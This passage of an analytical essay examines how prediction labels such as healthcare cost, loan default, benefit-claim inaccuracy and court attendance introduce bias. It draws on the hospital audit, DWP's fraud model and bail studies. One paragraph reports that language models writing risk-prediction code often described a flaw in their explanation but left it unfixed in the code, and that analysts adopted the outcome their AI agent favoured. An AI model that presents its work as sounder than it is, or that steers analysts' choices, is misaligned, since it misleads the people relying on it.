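| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group. The new group accounts for about 40 per cent more of the chronic illness than the old one and almost as much of the avoidable cost, but over a quarter less of the total cost. A hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would do worse with the new label. But these programmes mainly prevent sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. That is a good argument for using chronic conditions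 or avoidable cost as the label instead.

Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those among them with the worst predicted health.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the system unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases can be fixed.

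The result is impressive, but the 84 per cent figure probably overstates how much the repair helped. The test counted chronic conditions, and health was now part of what the model predicted, so some improvement on that measure was to be expected. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings would be a more independent check.

The better record also has faults. It includes a chronic condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources as well as disease. If Black patients see doctors less often, the record misses more of their illnesses, and the true gap was wider than 4.8 against 3.8. This strengthens the audit's main finding, since the missing diagnoses would make the bias look smaller. A simple count also gives well-controlled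 high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Finally, hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, and comparing scores with illness cannot confirm this.

### From one audit to a procedure

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues turned the method into a guide for managers, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021). It has four steps.

1. List every algorithm the organisation uses, and make someone responsible for keeping the list up to date.
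2. Screen each algorithm for bias. Write down its ideal target, which is what it ought to predict for the decision at hand, and its actual target, which is the label. Then check whether different groups with the same score have the same average on the ideal target, or on the closest available measure of it.
3. Retrain a biased algorithm on a label closer to the ideal target. If that is impossible, look for another remedy or stop using it.
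4. Set up routines to prevent the problem from returning, such as written records of each algorithm's purpose and regular checks.

The check in the second step has a simple mathematical form. With R for the score and H for the better record, such as the number of chronic conditions, the label passes if

E[H | R, group A] = E[H | R, group B]

at every score, with E again standing for the average. The hospital's product passed when H was cost and failed when H was illness.

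The *Playbook* distinguishes two ways an algorithm can treat a group badly. It may predict the wrong target, or it may predict the right target poorly for that group, perhaps because the training data included too few of its members. The *Playbook* says wrong targets are more common. Its writers base this on their experience with organisations that use algorithms, not on a representative sample, and because they were well known for finding a wrong target, they may have seen more such cases than usual. The claim is still useful advice on where to look, because developers already check for poor predictions but many never check the target.

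Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out what a comparison with a second record can prove. They call a record unbiased if, among people whose true condition is the same, the record does not depend on their group. Suppose that H is unbiased in this sense and results from the construct, as a blood test results from illness. If H differs between groups at the same score, then the construct must differ too, so the audit has found a real problem. If H does not differ, the construct may still do so, because a noisy record can hide the difference. An audit of this kind is therefore better at finding a bad label than at clearing a good one. (The logic runs the other way for a record of something that causes the construct, such as years of smoking for lung disease.)

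They also warn against fixing the model but keeping a biased label. For example, training a separate model for each racial group can make cost predictions more accurate for everyone. But since equally ill patients have unequal costs, this accuracy can make the scores a less fair guide to illness.

### Health care after 2019

New York's health and financial services departments responded quickly to the hospital study. In October 2019 they wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sells the product, telling it to stop using the product unless it could show that the product did not discriminate. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a broader rule under the Affordable Care Act. It prohibited discrimination through decision tools in patient care and required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability,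 and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A search of the inputs would have flagged the hospital's product because it used age and sex, but the fault was in what the product predicted.

Guidance for researchers has focused more on the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, set out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, makers of health datasets should state who chose the labels and how they produced them, and identify labels at high risk of bias, including proxies. An auditor can start from documents like these, but a developer can fill them in without comparing the label with anything.

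Other medical labels have had similar problems. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues review seven disputed algorithms and find a risk of label bias in several. One is the Framingham Risk Score, which doctors used to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. It predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients, but the label was too narrow to measure heart trouble in general because it left out heart failure, which is more common among these patients. Researchers later developed a score that also covered heart failure, stroke and disease of the arteries in the limbs.

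Lung cancer screening is a harder case. Some models predict who will get lung cancer. Another predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening, which sounds closer to what a doctor cares about. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of income and where they live, so a model of years gained may give them lower priority because of those disadvantages. Coots and colleagues list this as a potential label bias, but one could reply that the purpose of screening is to add years of life. More data would not settle which view is right.

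A hospital that cannot change its label can sometimes improve its risk scores by removing features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the high-needs patients and examines which risk factors a model should include when its label is biased. It recommends leaving out a feature if, with the other features held constant, the feature is related in opposite directions to the proxy and the true outcome. For example, people who live far from a clinic may be slightly sicker than average and cost much less. A model that predicts cost and includes distance will then rank them lower when they should rank higher. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of how the feature relates to illness, so the hospital still needs a better record of illness.

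### Who is a bad borrower?

Lenders have used explicit definitions of a positive case for longer than hospitals have. They label past borrowers "goods" or "bads", and a credit-scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will turn out bad. Lenders have to make at least three decisions before they can label a borrower.

A credit label depends partly on how late a payment must be to count as a default. Ninety days past due is a common choice, and the international Basel rules on bank capital use the same figure in their definition of default. A 30-day rule would produce more positive examples, but many would be people who forgot a bill or changed banks. The label also depends on the time window, often one or two years after the loan begins. A borrower who pays for 24 months and stops in the 25th is labeled good under a two-year window. A borrower who falls 95 days behind after losing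 a job, then repays everything with interest, is labeled bad if the rule uses the worst point in the window and good if it uses the position at the end.

The last choice is how to handle people who fit neither label clearly. A lender may count borrowers as good if they were never more than 30 days late and bad if they reached 90 days, then drop everyone else from the training data as "indeterminate". Siddiqi's handbook *Credit Risk Scorecards* (2006) advises keeping this group to no more than 10 to 15 per cent of accounts. Leaving them out gives the model a clearer contrast to learn, but if the lender also leaves them out of the test, the results will look better than they should, because future applicants will include people like them.

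Even with a perfect record of missed payments, a lender would still have to define "bad". A default on a small loan may cost less than a default on a large one, and a borrower who pays high interest may be profitable despite a high risk of default. The following example uses four borrowers with invented figures.

| Borrower | Chance of default | Loss if they default | Interest if they repay | Expected loss | Expected profit |
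|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2% | £9,000 | £200 | £180 | £16 |
| Ben | 5% | £2,000 | £300 | £100 | £185 |
| Carla | 10% | £600 | £150 | £60 | £75 |
| Dev | 20% | £1,000 | £700 | £200 | £360 |

Expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the loss. Expected profit is the chance of repayment multiplied by the interest, minus the expected loss. For Dev, that is 0.80 × £700 − £200 = £360.

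A lender with money for two loans chooses Asha and Ben if it ranks people by likelihood of default, Carla and Ben if it ranks them by expected loss, and Dev and Ben if it ranks them by profit. Switching from default to profit moves Dev, the borrower most likely to default, from last place to first, and Asha from first to last. Excellent models trained on the same four kinds of customer could produce all three rankings.

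Real loans show a similar pattern. Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto (2016), in *The Use of Profit Scoring as an Alternative to Credit Scoring Systems in P2P Lending*, examined 40,901 loans between individuals on an online platform. The factors that predicted a loan's rate of return differed from those that predicted default, and in their sample an investor who chose loans by predicted return did better than one who chose by predicted default. For an investor, this audit of the label succeeded because the loan records already contained a better one, the rate of return. This doesn't show that profit is the better label for a regulator, or for Dev, who has a one-in-five chance of defaulting on an expensive loan.

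### The applicants nobody lent to

A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels again, and it can make a model's predictions badly wrong. Suppose a bank rejects most applicants without a credit history but accepts a few whose employers vouch for them. Those few repay well, so a model trained on accepted applicants may not predict a higher risk of default for people without a credit history.

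Credit analysts use a set of techniques called reject inference to fill in rejected applicants' missing labels. The simplest version scores these applicants with a model built on the accepted ones, marks the worst scorers as bad, and retrains on everybody. The added labels mostly repeat the first model's predictions. Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*, argue that such methods cannot reliably help without further information or assumptions about how rejected applicants differ, because the accepted applicants' records do not contain that information.

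The lender can get better records by looking up how rejected applicants handled loans from other companies, although those who found a loan elsewhere may not be typical, and different terms may have made repayment easier or harder. It can also lend to a random sample of the people it would normally reject and accept that some will default.

How much the missing outcomes for rejected applicants matter seems to depend on how selective the lender was. Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models*, used data from a lender that had, unusually, given credit to almost everyone who applied. They built one model from all applicants and another from only those whom the lender's older scoring rule would have accepted. At the lender's usual cut-off, the two were almost equally accurate. Models trained only on low-risk applicants, however, were less accurate for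 applicants in general. Testing these models on similar low-risk applicants, as a lender normally would, overstated their accuracy, sometimes by a lot.

A model can also predict poorly for particular groups when its label is good. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that widely used American credit scores are noisier indicators of default for historically under-served groups. Most of the noise came from the credit reports, which contain less information about people who have borrowed little, rather than from how the scoring models fitted these groups. They estimate that making the scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approval for disadvantaged groups. The study finds this large problem while accepting default as the outcome, so the *Playbook*'s rule of thumb could lead an auditor of mortgage lending to look in the wrong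 place first.

### Error, fraud and a refused payment

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, a benefit for people out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can request an advance. Online advances soon attracted fraud, and the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported around 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months. Since 2021 DWP has used a classifier to score the requests, and a caseworker reviews the high-risk ones before payment.

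Fraud requires intent, so a claimant who hides a partner's wages commits fraud, while one who omits them after misunderstanding the question makes an error. The claim form looks the same in both cases. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* reports that DWP's label was whether the claim included an inaccuracy, so both claimants counted as positive examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of claimants in each of two groups commit fraud and that every fraud involves an inaccuracy. Honest claimants make mistakes 3 per cent of the time in the first group and 10 per cent in the second, perhaps because the second group has more complicated housing or weaker English. The equation from the first section then gives a positive label to about 5 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second. A model that predicts the label accurately will rate the second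 group as more than twice as risky, although both groups commit fraud at the same rate.

Outsiders cannot confirm exactly which cases DWP marked as positive. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the target only as "based on historic Advances outcome data". DWP withholds the description of the training data under an exemption meant to protect crime prevention. *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, UKAuthority's summary of a National Audit Office report, describes the training data as past claimant data and fraud referrals. The set of positive examples would differ depending on whether DWP marked claims that were inaccurate, claims referred on suspicion, or claims with a particular outcome, which may be only a decision not to pay.

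Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment. A fuller assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to a caseworker and how often the caseworker then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. A value of 1 means the same rate as the comparison group.

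| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Rate of refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

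(Claimants aged 66 and over had a referral rate 49 times that of the comparison group, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.)

A high referral rate alone proves little, because groups can differ in risk. Coots and colleagues give the example of lung cancer screening. In one trial, 74 per cent of Black participants and 62 per cent of White participants had a risk above the recommended threshold. Screening 62 per cent of every group would deny scans to some Black people who would benefit and give scans to some Asian and Hispanic people who would not.

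DWP's solution is to look at both columns and treat movement in the same direction as a good sign. On this basis it was satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness, but decided to retrain the model because of those for older claimants and non-UK nationals. This reasoning is odd, because a referred couple was only about a quarter as likely to have the advance refused as a referred single claimant. That ratio is worse than the 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65, which DWP did regard as a problem. DWP publishes only the ratios, but if it refused 40 per cent of the referred single claimants, it refused fewer than 10 per cent of the referred couples and delayed the rest for nothing. The gap could arise under a fair threshold if nearly all the referred couples were borderline cases, but the referred single claimants would then have to average at least four times the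 threshold risk.

The result for non-UK nationals is the reverse. The model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals, and caseworkers refused about the same share of referrals from each group. If refusal were a reliable sign of fraud, this would suggest that the model was finding a real difference in risk. But caseworkers may refuse more honest requests from non-UK nationals because foreign documents are harder to verify. The refusal rates in the second column would then look similar even if the model unfairly targeted non-UK nationals. Mhasawade and colleagues describe how a proxy's bias can be hidden in this way.

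Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model made the referral, and DWP mixes in requests that the model rated low-risk. These are sensible precautions against caseworkers just agreeing with the model, but they do not protect against mistakes that caseworkers would make anyway.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, also looked into the nationality question. It closed the matter without further action, partly because DWP had shown it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). The hospital product did not use race either.

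### When there is no better record

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with diagnoses and laboratory results, but DWP has nothing comparable for fraud. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's most senior official to MPs, states that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. It infers the level from its wider fraud figures, and its estimate for 2024/25 was between £0 and £60 million. A range that includes zero gives little basis for judging how well a classifier finds fraud, let alone whether it does so equally well for different groups.

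The department reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. (Its description of the random sample makes sense only if it drew the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests, since a sample split evenly between the two could not produce a ratio above 2.) This is useful evidence that the scores predict refusals, but the results for both the model and the random sample rely on caseworkers' decisions, so the comparison has the same weakness as the fairness figures. Schofield's letter puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates that this is less than 0.2 per cent of advances a year and reports that DWP would not say whether the model had paid for itself.

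An audit by group also requires knowing who belongs to each group. DWP asks claimants optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, but fewer than 70 per cent of the people the model flagged gave a usable answer. As a result, age is the only characteristic protected by equality law that the 2025 assessment covers. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

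One way to avoid the missing record is to change the model's purpose. DWP told the UK Parliament in *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and that its Targeted Case Reviews check claims "at risk of being incorrect". By November 2026 it was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). If the aim is to find and correct inaccurate claims, "contains an inaccuracy" is a good label, and an auditor can test it by checking a random sample of claims. The label is no longer suitable once anyone treats a flagged claimant as a suspected fraudster.

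If DWP wants to predict fraud, it could thoroughly investigate a random sample of requests and record inaccuracy and intent separately. This would cost money and inconvenience honest people, but it would give the department a better measure of fraud than refused payments. Investigators would still have to infer intent from what claimants wrote and did. They could reasonably disagree, for example, about a man who left out his savings because he thought of them as his daughter's.

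## Using the best proxy the data allow

DWP could pay for a random sample of thorough investigations, but most teams that build classifiers can't. They have to work with a database that someone else designed for billing or teaching. "Ultimately, you can't create data that don't exist," one healthcare data scientist told Guerdan and colleagues for their interview study *Measurement as Bricolage*.

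Practitioners have a good case for going ahead with an imperfect label. Collecting better data can burden the people it is meant to help. An interviewee who worked on a maths-tutoring platform, for example, opposed extra reading tests because they would take up lesson time. If nobody builds a model, a doctor, teacher or judge will still make the decision, often on a hunch that nobody has checked against any record. On this view, a label is good enough if it leads to better decisions than people would make without it.

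### How data scientists build a label

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare in late 2023. The interviewees described past projects, then worked through a hypothetical one in which they chose an outcome to represent a concept such as "academically at-risk".

Interviewees balanced five criteria for a label. Validity is whether the label captures the construct, and predictive performance is how well a model can reproduce the label. Simplicity matters because someone has to explain and maintain the system, and portability matters because another school or hospital may not keep the same records. The last criterion is the money, staff and time that a label requires. When a label fell short on one of these, interviewees changed it using one of five strategies.

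*Piggybacking* means adopting what others have already used. One interviewee suggested predicting whether university applicants would earn a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. Another borrowed the usual accuracy measure for automated essay scoring and found that the model with the best result almost never gave the top mark. Some pupils submitted an essay dozens of times trying to get that mark.

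*Composing* combines several records into one label. To measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students, an interviewee predicted their school grades from their standardised test scores and took the difference:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 would score −0.5. The measure agreed well with which students later stayed and graduated, and the interviewee, who also taught first-year students, noticed that those with low scores were more willing to copy homework. But the difference includes everything that affects grades but not test scores, so a student who had a night job or a strict teacher could also score −0.5.

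*Bridging* relies on a record that is easy to collect and checks it against one that is harder to collect wherever both exist. The tutoring interviewee wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers, but had reading scores from only a small fraction of schools. Pupils' behaviour in an early lesson predicted those scores reasonably well, so the team used it to identify weak readers in the other schools. This is the easiest of the five strategies to defend because it includes a test of the label, although schools that share their scores may differ from those that don't.

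*Refining* makes small changes to the rule that assigns the label. A data scientist working with veterinary records found that clinicians could not readily say which entries meant that a dog had diabetes. Together they looked for animals that the rule had misclassified, corrected the rule, and repeated this 20 to 30 times. The data scientist accepted that about 10 per cent of the labels would be wrong. Refining suits a category like canine diabetes, where a vet can usually say which cases are wrong. It may not settle a label like "struggling", because teachers who disagree about what the word means could still disagree after 30 rounds.

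*Swapping* replaces one outcome with another. A researcher who wanted to predict "health complications" in people with diabetes started with a cardiovascular outcome. It was hard to predict, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function that was more closely related to the biomarkers in the data, such as blood test results.

### Why labels drift towards what is predictable

Heart disease and kidney disease are both complications of diabetes, so either is a plausible label. When the researcher switched the label from heart disease to kidney disease, patients with failing kidneys and healthy hearts became positive examples, and patients with heart disease and healthy kidneys became negative ones. The researcher switched because kidney function was easier to predict, not because it mattered more. It was easier partly because the biomarkers used as features were closely related to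 the definition of the outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had found a real predictive signal.

Guerdan and colleagues found that interviewees often treated validity as flexible but had stricter standards for predictive performance. Several had a fixed minimum, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue with a project. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review that found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial. Guerdan and colleagues think standards are stricter for performance because it comes as a single number, while validity must be judged from several kinds of evidence.

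Suppose a team wants to find patients in need and could use either emergency admissions or missed appointments as its label. Its models have an AUC of 0.66 for admissions and 0.78 for missed appointments. If nurses assessed the same patients in person, the team might learn that the admissions model has an AUC of 0.64 for actual need and the appointments model only 0.57. The 0.7 rule rejects the better model, and the team has no way of knowing because it never sees the second pair of numbers. (All four are invented.)

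The effect grows if the team tries many outcomes. The team drops those that a model cannot predict and asks only whether the rest are defensible, so it will tend to end up with one that the institution records often and that can be partly predicted from its other records. This differs from a gradual widening of the concept, because people can go on meaning the same thing by "need" while it happens. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "standard erosion" for a selective lowering of standards over successive rounds of changes, and saw evidence of it in several projects.

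Requiring a minimum level of predictive performance is still reasonable. Even a perfectly valid label is useless if the model can't predict it better than chance, and a label may be hard to predict because it is full of errors. But as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* points out, it is unclear how well a model needs to predict a proxy, and picking a round number like 0.7 doesn't answer that question.

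The interviews cannot show how common this drift is, because the researchers recruited the fifteen people through their own professional networks and relied on the interviewees' memories. The interviewees also considered validity. One gave printed essays to former teachers and asked them to explain the marks, and another checked whether the share of patients with a disease label matched the known rate of the disease. The researchers suggest that teams set a minimum standard for every criterion, including validity, before they start. They oppose making teams fix the label in advance, because people often find a workable one only by trying things out. This seems a sensible compromise, though a minimum for validity will be harder to define and easier to dispute than a minimum AUC of 0.7.

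### From a good lead to a credit score

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a similar drift at a large American e-commerce firm, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

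Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that it mattered whether the dealer could finance the person, which made dealers' past decisions the natural label, but few dealers shared them. The team used credit scores instead. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without people's consent, and it had approximate ranges for only about a tenth of its leads. The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped. The business analysts then said that, according to market research and some word of mouth, a score above 500 made approval much more likely. This let the data scientists sort people into two groups, and a good lead came to mean a person with a credit score above 500.

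Passi and Barocas describe this as a chain of proxies. A person with a score of 480 whom a dealer had agreed to finance would be a positive example under the earlier label and a negative one under the later. A model trained on the later label might keep such people from reaching a dealer. They do not conclude that the earlier label was fairer, because a model of dealers' past decisions could reproduce the dealers' biases. They report that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version, and that the available data, costs and business needs influenced the choice far more.

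The project failed even with the final label. Too many leads were in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cut-off, and the best attempts to separate them were only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by zip code didn't help, and the team could not tell whether commercial data would help without buying it. The company halted the project two months later. One of the business analysts blamed the difficulty of telling different kinds of bad credit apart, and no longer described the problem as one of defining a good lead.

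Analysts can now leave some of these choices to a language model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 such models to write programs that predict risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The intended target was what would happen to each person without an intervention, but the records included people who had received one. One remedy is to train only on people who had not received an intervention. Without a hint, the five newest models wrote suitable code in 78 per cent of employment responses, 23 per cent of child-welfare responses and 2 per cent of healthcare responses. In 57 per cent of the child-welfare responses, they described the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99 to 100 per cent of responses were suitable.

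An analyst who gives no such instructions may well accept whatever target the model picks. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### Bail decisions

The best evidence that a proxy can improve decisions comes from bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on past New York City cases, with failure to appear in court as the main label.

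The researchers partly worked around the missing labels for jailed defendants because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, use the model to pick the ten riskiest for jail, and count how many of the other 80 missed court. They know the outcomes of all 80, and the two judges see similar people, so they can fairly compare this count with the number who missed court among the 80 the stricter judge released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to estimate outcomes, and they tried several assumptions about what judges might have noticed that was not in the records.

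In one simulation, following the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences. Even a model trained to predict the judges' own decisions did better than the judges, perhaps because it learned their general habits without their lapses. This result supports the practitioners' case particularly well because a judge's past decision is a poor label for risk.

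A model that improved court attendance by releasing more violent people would be undesirable, so Kleinberg and colleagues also checked outcomes other than the main label. In their simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the same gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. The gains also held when they allowed for the possibility that judges cared about a defendant's job or marriage.

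These checks are much stronger evidence than a high AUC, but they still depend on court and police records. Data on violent crime come from arrests, which Fogliato and colleagues found to be more likely in some places than others. Failure to appear depends less on policing, but the label applies equally to a defendant who fled the state and one who couldn't find a babysitter, and a judge might want to jail only the first.

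### What later studies found

Other researchers have confirmed that people often predict badly in such cases. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated an experiment in which members of the public had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. They got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not immediately learn whether each answer was right, and judges rarely get such feedback. However, these experiments score both people and algorithms against recorded outcomes. This gives an algorithm trained on those records an advantage over a person who correctly judges that someone will reoffend but never be caught.

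Judges also tend to be less accurate than an algorithm when they overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found this for 90 per cent of the 62 judges they studied, and most did no better than if they had overruled the algorithm at random. The working-paper version adds that the other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. That is only about six judges, but their results suggest that some judges use information that the records lack.

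Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a reanalysis of the New York data by Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model decide the cases where such mistakes occur improved the results, but letting it decide every case was better only under some ways of weighing jail against misconduct.

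The first randomised trial in real courts was less encouraging. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, by giving judges its recommendations in some cases and not others. Judges followed the recommendations about 70 per cent of the time. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. The trial does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, because the tool is much simpler than their model, but it does show that giving judges a risk score does not guarantee such gains.

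### Taking a label into a higher-stakes setting

The tutoring interviewee accepted an imperfect measure of reading partly because the application "isn't high stakes", and might have been stricter about a model for university admissions. The diabetes researcher was only demonstrating a new method and would have taken the problem with the kidney outcome more seriously in a clinic. Both positions are reasonable. If the reading measure is wrong, the company may keep a badly worded lesson, which it can rewrite later.

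Another team may copy the label without knowing why its first users accepted its faults. Someone building a tool for clinics could find the diabetes model, adopt its outcome and cite it as a precedent. Guerdan and colleagues have no direct evidence of this, because they did not follow any label from one project to another. But hospitals have made a similar mistake by using predicted cost, a sensible target for an insurer's budget, to decide who needed extra care. To make careless copying less likely, Guerdan and colleagues suggest a form on which a team compares the old and new projects' goals, data and reasons for choosing the label.

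Sometimes no label is good enough. One interviewee was building a model to find patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. The model predicted test results accurately, but doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. Testing it on held-back cases could not reveal the problem, because those patients had looked ill too. The team considered several workarounds and then abandoned the project, even though it had strong support from others in the organisation.

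The same interviewee had said that you can't create data that don't exist. After the project ended, they learned about case-control methods, biostatistics techniques that suited the data they already had.

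## Treating the definition as a political choice

Doctors broadly agree on what coeliac disease is, so the team that abandoned its coeliac model knew what it was trying to detect. But two people can read everything a man has posted online, agree on every fact about him, and still disagree about whether he is an extremist.

Some critics conclude that a contested category has no correct label for a developer to find. Someone has to decide where the category ends, and any decision will favour some people's values over others'. On this view, the main questions are who has the right to decide and how the people affected can get the decision changed. Nevada's legislators redefined the "at-risk pupil" in law, and voters can remove them from office. A data scientist who replaces one outcome with another because the second is easier to predict makes a similar choice, often without anyone outside the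 team noticing.

### Disputes that evidence cannot end

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) argues that a dispute over the proper use of a word can be endless and still reasonable on both sides. Two people who disagree about whether a picture was painted in oils or tempera agree on what the words mean and can look for evidence, but if they argue about whether the picture is a work of art, they may disagree about what a work of art is.

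Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the team that plays best is the champion. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and try to win over everyone else. There is no general rule for weighing speed against direction, yet the teams are all playing the same game, which they learned by imitating the same admired players. Gallie sets seven conditions for a concept of this kind.

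1. It is appraisive, meaning that it credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. The concept is open, because new circumstances can change what counts in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and has some understanding of their criteria.
6. All sides derive their use from an exemplar, an original model whose authority they accept.
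7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop the achievement.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie adds the other two to rule out confusion, where people use one word for two different things and could stop arguing once they noticed. Democracy is one of his real examples. It can mean mainly that a majority can remove the government, that every citizen has an equal chance of office, or that citizens take a continuous part in political life. People who rank these differently can all claim to be heirs of the French Revolution.

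"Extremist" and "hate speech" meet some of the conditions better than others.

| Condition | "Extremist" | "Hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Valued achievement | No, the word condemns | No, the word condemns |
| Several parts | Yes: beliefs, aims, conduct | Yes: target, wording, intent, harm |
| Different rankings of the parts | Yes | Yes |
| Open to change | Yes | Yes |
| Each side understands the others' criteria | Sometimes | Sometimes |
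| Shared exemplar | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Useful competition | Doubtful | Doubtful |

It may not matter much that extremism fails the first condition. People usually call someone an extremist for attacking something they value, such as democracy, so a dispute about what democracy requires easily becomes a dispute about who its enemies are. The concept is also clearly open to revision. *Redefining Extremism* (2024), from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that working definitions should change with their context, and points out that in 2011 the main threat came from al-Qa'ida and the internet mattered far less.

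The missing exemplar is a bigger problem, especially on the reading in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014), which treats that condition as the key to Gallie's theory. Nearly everyone accepts al-Qa'ida as a clear case of extremism, but people who argue about the word are not competing to continue al-Qa'ida's work. On the last condition, Gallie himself wondered whether the competition over "democracy" was inflaming conflicts more than it was improving anything.

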